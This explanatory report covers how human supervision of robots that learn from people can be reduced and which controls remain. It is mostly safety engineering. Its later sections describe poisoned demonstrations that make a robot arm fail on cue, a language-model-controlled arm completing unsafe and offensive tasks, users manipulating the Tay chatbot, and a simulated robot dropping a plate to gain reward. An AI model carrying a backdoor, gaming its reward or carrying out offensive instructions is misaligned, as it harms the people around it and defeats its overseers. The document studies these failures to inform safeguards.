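# Reducing human supervision of robots that learn from people, and the controls that remain

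## Robots that learn from people, and the ways a person can supervise them

A learning robot changes its behaviour with experience, including after deployment. Many such robots learn from the people around them. While they learn, someone usually watches them, approves their actions or stands ready to stop them. As the robots improve, the people who pay for this supervision want to reduce it. Whether they can do so safely depends on what the supervisor was actually doing.

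*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes a small humanoid robot that tutored children aged eight to ten at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. The child sat across a large touchscreen from the robot and played a game about food webs, dragging animals to the things they eat. An adult with a tablet sat out of the child's view. In the log of one child's first minute, the robot proposed an encouragement at 14.6 seconds, and the adult confirmed it at 16.9. At 20.6 seconds the robot proposed congratulations, but at 23.4 the adult chose a hint instead, and the robot moved a dragonfly towards a fly. Of the robot's eight proposals in that minute, the adult let two through, replaced two and answered the other four with "wait".

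A person can be both a robot's teacher and its supervisor. She teaches the robot by giving it demonstrations, corrections and feedback to learn from. She also watches it and can stop, correct or replace its actions.

### How a robot learns from a person

She was shaping the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm's policy as taking in camera images, joint angles and force readings and putting out the next motor command. In Plymouth, the input was 210 numbers describing the game and the interaction, such as how much energy each animal had left and how long it had been since the child last touched something, and the robot had 655 actions to choose from.

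Engineers can write a robot's rules by hand when its setting is uniform enough, as it is for a vacuum cleaner on a flat floor. But Chernova and Thomaz (2014) pointed out in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* that every household has its own layout and rules, such as keeping a certain knife out of the dishwasher because it rusts, and that nobody can program all of this in advance. The people who live there already know these details, so they should be able to teach them to the robot.

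People can teach a robot by demonstration, often through teleoperation, which means controlling the robot directly, from nearby or far away. They can also correct the robot when it goes wrong, or reward or praise it. The Plymouth software, for example, stored each proposal the adult accepted with a score of +1 and each one she refused with −1. People can also tell the robot what to do. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a person who has watched a robot fail to place a cup can say "grasp the cup from the top", and the system updates a file describing the skill and builds a new policy from it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines typed corrections with demonstrations to teach a robot arm preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Participants typed their corrections while watching a simulated arm, because some of the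 methods being compared moved the arm erratically. The researchers then used the same corrections to train a policy for a physical arm.

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to reduce the total difference between its actions and the teacher's across all recorded situations. The policy learns only from those situations. If a gripper drifts slightly off an object, into a position that no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good action for it, and the next error moves the gripper further off. DAgger, a method from 2011, addressed this by having an expert specify what to do in the situations the policy itself reaches. HG-DAgger (2019) let the expert take full control at any moment. People now often teach robots this way, and each takeover produces a recorded correction.

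In reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, receives a reward (1 for a stable grasp, say, and 0 otherwise) and shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. On real hardware, every trial takes time and wears the robot, and something has to reset the scene afterwards. A person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector also has to judge each attempt. *From Evaluating to Teaching*, a 2018 paper by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, notes that a person who gives the reward spares the designers from writing a formula for success and can also anticipate what an action will lead to. But a teacher who can only give rewards cannot stop an action. The paper therefore argues that teachers need "human control", the capacity to ensure that the robot executes a desired behaviour.

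Either kind of learning produces updates. An update is a change to the policy, or to another learned part, that goes into use.

### Levels of supervision

Researchers have long ranked robots by how independent they are. A well-known scale, from Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, runs from teleoperation to full autonomy. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) objected in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* that such scales measure only the amount of human involvement. Examples in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, by Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), support this objection. They include robots that act for themselves in some respects but leave all the perceiving, or the checking of plans, to a person. Human involvement is still what matters to someone supervising a robot, who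 needs to know what they must notice, how fast they must act and what they can still prevent.

In teleoperation, a person chooses the robot's movements. They must notice everything the task depends on, often through cameras, and react at the speed of the task. They can prevent nearly any unwanted action because, faults and signal delays aside, the robot does only what they command. The operator's work can be lighter when a language model turns general commands into the robot's detailed movements, as in systems covered by *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that pair robots with language models.

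In supervised autonomy, the robot chooses its actions and a person can overrule them before or during execution. The strictest form requires approval of each action. The robot proposes an action and waits while the person judges whether it suits the moment. Only the situation limits how long the person can take, and the robot does nothing without approval, so a distracted supervisor causes a delay rather than a wrong action. Some experimenters in the review approve each reply from a language model before the robot speaks it. Approval can block any bad proposal, but it cannot prevent harm caused by waiting. In an example from the 2018 paper by Senft and colleagues, a car that detects an obstacle may not have time to wait for approval to brake, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous.

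A veto within a time window reverses the default by treating silence as consent. The robot announces an action and carries it out after a short delay unless the person cancels it, which is how the Plymouth tablet worked. The person must therefore spot each bad proposal before the window closes. In the log of that first minute, the adult answered seven of the eight proposals within three seconds, which gives an idea of the pace.

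If the window shrinks to nothing, the person is watching a robot already in motion. Any moment at which they stop it, correct it or take over is an intervention, and interventions tend to come late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list the reasons: supervisors get distracted, small errors become visible only once they have piled up, and a supervisor who has come to trust the robot waits to see whether it will recover. They model the supervisor as someone who keeps a running total of the robot's errors, c(s, a) for each situation s and action a, over the last w steps, and who steps in when

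c(s, a) summed over the last w steps > α.

A focused supervisor has a low threshold α and reacts promptly, while a distracted or trusting one has a high α and reacts only to large errors or a long run of small ones. In the simulated trials, the human expert sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and stepped in when they thought it was in trouble. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, relying on simple cues such as a robot stuck near a wall. The others knew the robot better and gave it longer to recover. Only five of the 27 counted as experienced. Waiting also does little harm when a robot has stalled in a tunnel, but it would do more if a robot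 arm were about to hit someone.

With help on call, nobody has to watch. The robot works alone and asks for a person when it needs one. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots driving off-road, describes the change as one from continuous control to intermittent supervision. The person must notice the call and then work out, starting cold, what is going on. How fast they have to be depends on whether the robot can wait safely in the meantime. They can prevent only the failures that lead to a call, and a mistake that the robot does not detect passes without one. (Companies that sell home robots can staff such a service with remote operators.)

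In a later audit, the person looks for patterns in logs and recordings, perhaps days afterwards. They can use what they find to stop an event from happening again, but not to prevent the original one.

One robot can operate at several levels at once. The 2018 paper suggests sorting actions into types, each with its own approval process. A robot might then choose its own words of encouragement but wait for approval before touching anyone.

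### Four jobs that look like one

Luo and colleagues distinguish four things a person can do for a learning robot: take control to prevent harm, supply a correction for it to learn from, judge an outcome, and approve a change. They want separate records for each, because otherwise the same event can count as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy at the same time. For example, if an arm's grip slips as it lifts a glass and the supervisor takes over and completes the lift, most records would show one intervention.

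The distinction matters because a person can do one of these jobs well and another badly in the same few seconds. The supervisor saved the glass, but their movements may not have been a good example for the robot to learn from. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot as it trained on three tasks. The researchers compared each human correction with the action the robot would have taken, and the human's was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. The timing of a correction can also limit what the robot learns. Zhu and colleagues observe that if a supervisor takes over just before a vehicle hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

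Then somebody has to judge the outcome. The glass ended up where it should, so a careless person might record the episode as a success, and a learning method that credits the whole episode will then reinforce the grip that slipped. Luo and colleagues cite a method, TORL-VLA, that avoids this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions with a success achieved after a person took over. It needs a record of who was in control at each moment. The fourth job comes later, after the software has used the episode to update the policy, when someone decides whether the new policy runs on the real arm. That could well be a different person who didn't see the episode.

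### Fewer takeovers and less oversight

Because the jobs are separate, one can shrink while the others grow. In a hypothetical example, a sorting robot works with help on call, so nobody spends hours just watching it, and each takeover lasts two minutes.

| Human work per week | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | 60 takeovers, 2 h | 10 takeovers, 20 min |
| Supplying corrections | 3 h | 4 h |
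| Judging outcomes | 1 h | 3 h |
| Approving updates | 1 h | 2 h |
| Total | 7 h | 9 h 20 min |

Takeovers have fallen by five sixths, but human work has risen by a third. This can have ordinary causes. The remaining failures are rare, so someone has to stage them to demonstrate the remedy. More jobs finish with nobody watching, so someone has to check the results, and each update needs testing in case it broke something that used to work. A company that reported only takeovers would appear to have nearly eliminated supervision. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these kinds of work separately, along with what triggers a call, who has authority to respond and how quickly they can act.

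### Why people want less supervision, and why some want to keep it

Supervising a robot full-time takes as much labour as the robot could save, and continuous monitoring limits how many robots an organisation can run. In schools, for example, one-to-one tutoring is known to work, but large classes and tight budgets keep it scarce. Senft and colleagues wanted a robot tutor that an adult would operate at first and that would gradually take over. Heavy workloads also lead people teaching a robot to make mistakes, which can pass into its policy. Human teaching is also slow. At one example per second, a million examples take more than 250 hours.

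Those who want to keep supervision point first to safety. In therapy and teaching, a badly behaved robot can distress someone, and lost trust often does not return. They also want a person to be accountable for what the robot did. Finally, teachers and therapists know how to help a struggling child, but few are roboticists, and when they step back the robot loses its best source of lessons. *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (2009) proposed that a robot should be able to explore by itself and still take full advantage of a human partner when one is present.

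Better technology will not settle the disagreement. Baraka and colleagues note that the amount of autonomy remains a design choice within what is technically possible. In *ARC*, an untested governance proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) distinguish capability, which belongs to the robot, from permission, which depends on the place, the people present and the oversight. They would give learning robots less permission than robots that no longer learn because, they argue, a robot that learns on site is a different machine a month after its assessment. Luo and colleagues focus on where human attention goes rather than on its total amount. They would direct it to the moments before an irreversible contact, situations outside the robot's training, conflicting signals about an outcome, and proposals to change a part that safety depends on.

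However far routine supervision shrinks, people should keep the power to stop the robot, confine it to certain places or tasks, refuse an update or restore an earlier policy, and put it back under closer watch. These remaining powers are called residual control. They depend partly on fixed limits, which are bounds on the robot's actions that its own learning cannot change, such as a top speed, and partly on protected tests, which are checks of the robot's performance that its learning process cannot alter. Luo and colleagues would place the emergency stop, the workspace limits and the authority to approve new versions in a service that the learning software does not control. Even then, some of these powers can only prevent further damage, since restoring an earlier policy does not repair an object the robot has already crushed.

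## Why behaviour is hard to predict early in learning

People need to be able to stop and confine a robot that is still learning, partly because nobody, including its maker, can predict exactly what it will do. The robot tries actions whose results it does not know and meets situations its few examples did not cover. Its teachers contradict each other and themselves. It can also settle on a rule that fits every lesson but is not the one they meant to teach.

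### Trying unknown actions

In the simplest form of exploration, a robot learning by reinforcement usually takes the action it currently rates highest and picks at random the rest of the time. A designer can set how often it picks at random, but not which actions it picks. Early in learning, its ratings are also little better than guesses, so the action it rates highest may be as bad as a random one.

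Bad behaviour early in learning can add up. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares training methods on a simulated task where grass was off limits. A standard trial-and-error method spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance, and it still went onto the grass afterwards because its training maximised reward and did not specifically minimise time there. The other methods trained inside a learned model of the task, so they broke no rules in the task itself during training.

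A policy that practises in a model can learn to exploit the model's flaws. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a research robot that could not physically reproduce a behaviour that had earned high rewards in a simulator. The designers also built the robot to learn directly on its hardware. Its motors are large for its size and its joints keep its parts from colliding, so its body tolerates random movement, but these features do not protect a person standing next to it.

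### Few examples and growing errors

A robot that copies demonstrations doesn't have to explore, but its small errors can still build up as it drifts away from what it was shown. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, worked out how bad this can get. They write the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t as x(t) and the robot's action as u(t), so that

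x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where the robot does not know f, the physics of the task. It sees only recordings of a teacher, each H steps long. For some tasks, they proved, the robot's error when it acts for itself is larger than its error on the teacher's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with H. As an illustration with assumed numbers, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10 per cent a step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

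Surprisingly, this happens even in stable systems, where the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own teacher, and the robot cannot tell from the recordings which one it is in. The actions that keep one system steady destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the teacher. A robot that copies well must therefore act in a way that makes its small errors grow in one of the two systems.

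This is a worst case, and it applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, without much randomness. Simple copying avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. In the paper's simulations, policies that committed to several actions at a time also accumulated less error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. The problem matters to a supervisor because a robot can match its teacher closely at each recorded step and still end a long task far from where the teacher would have.

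The world can also change in ways the robot cannot see. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm learned to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved first. The trained policy always slid it. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and the robot failed every time, even though its demonstrations had included a method that would have worked.

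### Inconsistent teachers

Learning methods usually assume that a reward or a correction has one fixed meaning. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) was an early test of this assumption. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by using a mouse to send it rewards between −1 and +1. The software treated each reward as a judgement of what had just happened, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. They also rewarded the robot more often as they saw that rewards worked.

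The same number could mean "well done", "try that one" or "keep going". All but one of the teachers still succeeded, which suggests that inconsistent teaching need not ruin the result, though it does make behaviour during learning harder to predict.

People who correct a robot are also inconsistent in how often they miss its mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in a quarter of its attempts for half of the participants and in three quarters for the others. People missed 11.3 per cent of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and 2.8 per cent with the good one, perhaps because they gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt. The researchers had expected people to trust the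 better robot too much and miss its mistakes. People also missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

This matters because some learning methods treat silence as approval. With such a method, the robot would take each missed correction as a sign that it had done well, and this would happen most often while it was still bad at the task. (The arm in the study only followed a script, although participants believed it was learning from them, so Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect on learning.)

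Teachers also struggle to notice that their lessons are going wrong. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people judge from a robot's behaviour whether it has learned. In some, the robot was not learning, but its scripted gaze and responses convinced people that it was, and they adjusted their demonstrations to suit the robot.

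### A different rule from the one the teacher meant

Even consistent demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to put a cup on the left or the right according to a written instruction. Across the 200 demonstrations, a purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup always went right with no towel. The robot could therefore match every demonstration either by following the instruction or by ignoring it and using the cup's colour and the towel.

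One model scored 100 per cent on the combinations it had seen in training. When the researchers rearranged them, for example by asking for the purple cup on the right, it chose the wrong side in every trial. A closely related model, trained on the same demonstrations but with a different pretrained component for processing images and text, chose the wrong side in only 27.5 per cent of the rearranged trials. Nobody could have told from the demonstrations alone which rule each robot would learn.

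A robot that learns the wrong rule can also do damage. In another *CUPID* experiment, an arm had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement happened to occur more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled sideways even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in only 44 per cent of attempts.

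Rewards can also leave out part of what people want. *OopsieVerse* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to place a plate on a target and was rewarded only for the task. It learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to reduce the distance to the target. When the researchers added a penalty for damage, it learned to put the plate down more gently.

### What a maker can promise

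Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, argued that for reasons like these the makers of learning robots may be unable to guarantee how their machines will behave, and asked who should then answer for the damage. Buyers would like a manual that guarantees how the robot will behave under normal conditions. The obvious place to look for such a guarantee is the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

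The theory concerns a learner that sees examples drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution D and must find a rule h that matches an unknown target rule. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can, for any error ε and any risk δ above zero, use a reasonable amount of data and computation to find a rule for which

Pr[ error of h on D ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. Suppose the learner picks from a finite set H of candidate rules, the right rule is among them, and the learner's choice fits every example. It is then a standard result that

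m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. As an illustration, with a million candidate rules, an error of 2 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, about 920 examples will do. That looks like something a manufacturer could print in a manual.

Marino and Tamburrini gave several reasons why the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning usually can't guarantee that a robot will learn the right rule. Some classes of simple rules are not PAC-learnable, such as rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". This result applies only to learners that must state their answer in that same form, and a learner with a more flexible format can learn these rules. Their other objections are harder to get around. The theory assumes that the candidate rules include a close match to the right one, but nobody can check this for a task like recognising tigers in pictures, because nobody can write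 down the right rule. It also assumes that the examples contain no mistakes, but people make mistakes when they teach robots. Other versions of the theory relax both assumptions, but they guarantee only a rule close to the best candidate available, which may be poor.

In practice, developers test the robot on examples kept out of its training rather than relying on the theory. But Marino and Tamburrini pointed out that a good test score does not exclude overfitting. A rule overfits if some other rule fits the training examples no better but does better across all cases. A test reveals this only if its examples represent the cases the robot will meet later. If the training and test examples omit the same kinds of cases, the robot can do well on both and fail afterwards. Developers have to guess whether this is so, because nobody has seen the later cases. Justifying that guess is as hard as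 the philosophical problem of induction, which is how to justify any conclusion about unobserved cases from observed ones.

Finally, ε limits how often the robot errs, but not how much harm each error causes. Suppose robot A errs in 2 per cent of its actions and each error causes one unit of harm, while robot B errs in 0.1 per cent and each error causes 1,000 units. B errs a twentieth as often as A, but it causes an average of 1 unit of harm per action, fifty times A's average of 0.02.

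Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, generalised the argument. A robot needs background assumptions to learn anything from experience. Reinforcement learning, for example, depends on assumptions about the environment. These assumptions are conjectures, so any predictions that rest on them are conjectures too. They called for research into anticipating harmful errors in particular.

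Later experiments support the 2006 paper's claims. The cup-placing robot had learned the wrong rule despite a perfect test score, and no amount of testing with the original bin would have revealed what happened when its weight shifted. The theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues adds a problem that the paper did not raise. PAC learning assumes a fixed distribution of situations, but a robot's own errors change which situations it encounters.

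Some of these failures now have remedies. Gerigk and colleagues changed the training so that images became a less stable guide to the task, and the robot that had failed every crossed trial then passed them all. *CUPID* traced failures back to the demonstrations behind them and removed those demonstrations, which raised success on the bookshelf task from 44 to 84 per cent. But both remedies depended on seeing the failure first. *CUPID* works from recorded attempts, and Gerigk and colleagues tuned their method on crossed trials and do not yet have a reliable way to tune it without them.

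The argument is also limited to what a robot will do. A maker can still promise that the robot will not do certain things, since a mechanical cap on speed holds whatever it has learned. But Luo and colleagues reviewed safeguards that keep a learning robot within a certified safe region and found that the guarantees depend on assumptions about sensing, delays and operating conditions. None of the safeguards they covered gives an unconditional probability of physical safety. Twenty years on, a maker can honestly offer a guarantee if it states the assumptions, and someone still has to check whether they hold in a particular kitchen or classroom.

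### Social errors and bad teachers

Errors are harder to define for a robot that learns social behaviour. A force sensor can detect a collision, but not that the robot has congratulated a child who had just given up. Designers cannot simply list the bad actions in advance, because the same words can encourage a child at one moment and distress them a minute later.

A robot can also upset someone without touching them. *Robot In Macau Gets "Arrested" For Harassing Pedestrian* (Chee, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot startled a 70-year-old woman in a Macau street in March 2026. It did not touch her, but she felt unwell and spent the night in hospital. A man was operating the robot, so this was not a failure of learning, but it shows that limiting a robot's force would not prevent some kinds of harm.

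A robot's social errors can also affect how people teach it. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. A lifelike robot might therefore lose its teachers' goodwill early in learning, when it makes the most errors and most needs their help.

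Some people also teach badly on purpose. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that learned partly from its conversations. No person approved its messages before they appeared. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, in some cases just by telling it to repeat them, and Microsoft took it offline.

The closest later cases in robots are experiments. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, showed that a few bad demonstrations among several hundred good ones can make a robot arm fail on cue while it otherwise performs normally. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, studied instructions rather than demonstrations. They gave an arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five unsafe or offensive tasks, including drawing a Nazi flag on a whiteboard, and it completed all five, with one attempt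 at each. In their simulated tests, none of the models refused anything. These robots did not learn from the instructions they followed, but a robot that learns from whoever speaks to it could also retain what it learned from such instructions.

### Is the early phase the most dangerous?

It seems natural to conclude that a robot is most dangerous when it has just started to learn. Some simple arithmetic makes this less obvious. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose a robot tutor takes 300 actions in a session and explores in 10 per cent of them by picking at random, and that 2 per cent of the actions available to it are unacceptable. That gives

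300 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.6

unacceptable acts a session, with at least one in about 45 per cent of sessions. Later the robot explores only 1 per cent of the time, and the figure falls to 0.06, or one act in about 17 sessions. But by then the maker may have sold a thousand of these robots, with nobody watching them. Each round of sessions then produces 60 unacceptable acts.

The early robot also had a supervisor. If the supervisor misses 11.3 per cent of the bad acts, the rate that Wang and colleagues found with their poor robot, about 0.07 a session get through. That is roughly the same as for the later robot with no supervisor. The tenfold improvement has made up for the supervisor's absence and achieved nothing beyond that. (The real figure could be worse, since a shape in the wrong hole is easier to spot than a badly timed remark to a child.)

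The calculation probably makes the later robots look better than they are, because it counts only random exploration and assumes that their preferred actions are always acceptable. A robot that has learned to follow the towel instead of the instruction will keep doing so even if it never explores again. A thousand robots with the same policy would share that flaw, and could all fail after the same change. With nobody watching, a robot can also repeat an error until someone complains, or a learned success check can mistakenly record the error as a success.

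The early phase is also more worrying in some ways. The robot's errors are more varied, so a supervisor has less idea what to look for, and they affect people who are still deciding whether to trust the robot. By the time a robot works alone, its makers should at least know its common failures.

Luo and colleagues note that a self-improving robot can do harm both while it practises and after an update goes into use, when it may act in ways that its existing monitors were not designed for. An update can therefore bring back some of the unpredictability of early learning, possibly after the supervisor has left.

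A robot makes the most errors early in learning, but it may not do the most harm then. The harm depends on how many errors get past a supervisor, how serious they are and how many robots can make them. In the tutor's case, more practice and a lower exploration rate did not change the 2 per cent of actions that were unacceptable. If the designers could remove half of those actions before learning started, they would halve both the 0.6 unacceptable acts in an early session and the 60 across the later fleet.

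## Setting fixed limits before the robot starts to learn

Before a robot starts to learn, designers can set fixed limits that rule out some harmful actions. These limits have to hold even if the robot learns the wrong rule. Some are as simple as a number in a motor controller. Others are programs that predict an action's consequences, and these protect people only while the predictions are accurate.

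### A closed list of permitted actions

With a closed list, the robot's software can carry out only the actions on the list. The Plymouth tutor had 655 actions. If 2 per cent of them were unacceptable, as in the earlier illustration, that would be about 13, and a designer could read through the list and delete any that would never suit a child.

A robot controlled by a language model needs a firmer boundary, because the model may be able to write programs. *ETA* (2026) describes an AI agent that can call only the operations a separate service provides, such as moving and gripping. The agent cannot reach other controllers or define its own reward, and the drivers behind the service apply each device's safety limits. The laboratory robot in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) starts in a dry-run mode that allows only simulated experiments. Someone must change a setting before the robot can use real hardware,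 and can also restrict it to a list of named experiments.

A closed list of actions works only if each entry is acceptable wherever the robot might use it. "Put the cup down" is harmless on a table but not on a keyboard. Lists also don't suit a policy that outputs motor commands, because those commands vary over a continuous range.

### Caps on speed, force and reach

A cap limits the policy's commands before they reach the motors. If the policy outputs a speed of 2 m/s and the cap is 0.5 m/s, the motors receive a command for 0.5 m/s. Caps on reach keep the robot inside a region, and limits on joint angles can stop two parts of an arm from closing on someone's hand.

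Many force caps come from measurements of pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) traces them to a project at the University of Mainz, which measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 regions of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, uses such thresholds to limit force and pressure. It treats flesh as a spring of stiffness K, which absorbs the robot's energy of motion as it compresses. A robot with effective mass m and speed v therefore produces a peak force F given by

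½mv² = F²/(2K).

A designer can work backwards from the highest acceptable force to the highest acceptable speed. (The volunteers were all healthy adults, so a robot for children or frail people needs further evidence.)

A single speed cap can be too high for some contacts and lower than necessary for others. An ISO standard for industrial robots treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that this fails for heavy robots and sharp tools. Their arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg in one test, so its kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s would be 0.13 joules. That is below their limit of 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with a hand, but above their limits of 0.11 joules for a face and 0.02 joules for a hand trapped by an edged tool. If the hand is free to move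 away, the limit for the same edge rises to 0.375 joules.

Their system therefore calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be in the next moments, checks whether contact could trap the person, and slows the arm accordingly. They simulated it using the recorded movements of six people. With a blunt tool, the arm covered 92.6 per cent of the path it would have covered with no safety system. It covered 38.5 per cent with a constant speed cap of 0.25 m/s, and 6.8 per cent when it had to stop whenever someone came within 1.17 metres of its base. The real arm then pressed tools against a force-measuring device, and no reading exceeded its limit.

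The guarantee assumes that the system locates the person within a known error and delay, that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that the arm follows its commands closely. It also assumes that people do not push themselves into painful contact. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has since applied collision limits to a general-purpose learned policy, using a method described below.

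### Stopping distance

A robot that must stop before it reaches something has to satisfy

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t the delay before it starts to brake, a its deceleration and d the space available. The first term is the distance it covers during the delay and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The highest permissible speed is therefore

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

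Suppose a robot has half a metre in which to stop and brakes at 2 m/s². If a sensor triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds, the robot can move at up to about 1.23 m/s. If a person has to notice the problem and press a button, and this takes 1.2 seconds, the limit is about 0.39 m/s.

Suppose the robot moves at 1.23 m/s anyway and relies on the supervisor to stop it. It covers the available half metre in 0.41 seconds, while the supervisor is still reacting, and it would need about 1.85 metres to stop. Since supervisors often step in late, the assumed reaction time of 1.2 seconds may also be too short.

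These figures assume that the obstacle stays still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit with automatic braking falls to about 0.34 m/s. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, no speed is low enough, because the person covers the half metre in 0.31 seconds even if the robot is still. A human stop therefore cannot replace an automatic limit at close range, but it can still prevent harm that develops more slowly.

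The sensor must also detect the person before contact. Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor that made their robot arm react within 0.1 seconds of touching something. Reactions after contact come too late to reduce the first peak of force much, so they mainly help by releasing someone the arm has trapped.

### Keeping a route back to a safe state

A robot can obey its speed limit and still get too close to a staircase to stop in time. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a robot should explore only places from which it has at least a chosen probability of being able to return to a home state.

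Some newer systems check for such a route before every movement. Thumm and colleagues' system plans a short movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. If the whole plan passes the safety check, the arm makes the movement. If not, the arm brakes along the last path that passed. The arm starts at rest and moves only when it has a verified way to stop, so it always has one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a similar method on a simulated car, checking each proposed action by simulating it followed by a fallback policy.

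Both guarantees hold only if stopping is safe. Stopping is safe for the simulated car, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall over, and an arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand may keep pressing. Designers have to decide what counts as a safe state for each robot and check that the robot can reach it.

### Shields that replace forbidden actions

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action the policy outputs and replaces any that would break a rule. An early version from 2018 expressed rules such as "never enter this region" in a formal language and relied on a model of the robot's surroundings.

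Many current shields use a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They require

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the shield typically chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal.

Wilkinson and colleagues build such a function from sensor data while the robot works, and it covers the whole arm and anything the arm is holding. On a benchmark of simulated tasks, the shield raised the share of trials without collisions from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, but the robot still collided in about one trial in eleven. They also ran the method on a real arm in cluttered scenes while people interfered. The, condition on h can fail to prevent a collision if the robot misperceives its surroundings.

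Better prediction helps, but it has not removed every failure. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter looked ahead using an exact copy of the simulator, which no real robot has. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination it rose from 65.7 to 91.4 per cent, which left about one episode in twelve unsafe. The filter can also reduce task success, which in one case fell from 88 to 83 per cent.

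A policy can learn to work with its shield. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same shield on during and after training, so the policy learns strategies that seldom trigger it. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead uses a shield and a matching reward during training so that the policy can later run without the shield, and it tests such policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid. This training reduces unsafe actions, but without the shield, safe behaviour is learned rather than a fixed limit, and a later update could remove it.

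### A learned risk estimate and a recovery policy

Some failures are hard to describe in a rule, such as pushing a ball so that it rolls out of reach. *Recovery RL* (2020) instead learned to recognise danger from recorded data. One policy worked on the task, and a second took over to guide the robot to safety when a failure seemed likely.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, developed this idea for a real arm. Before each action, a learned model imagines the next H steps and adds up the risk:

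risk = Σ γ^(i−t) × P(failure at step i), for i from t to t + H,

where t is the present step and γ is a discount, usually below 1, that gives later steps less weight. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. To train these parts, people spent 30 to 60 minutes per task teleoperating the arm. They demonstrated the task, recoveries from near-failures, and the failures themselves.

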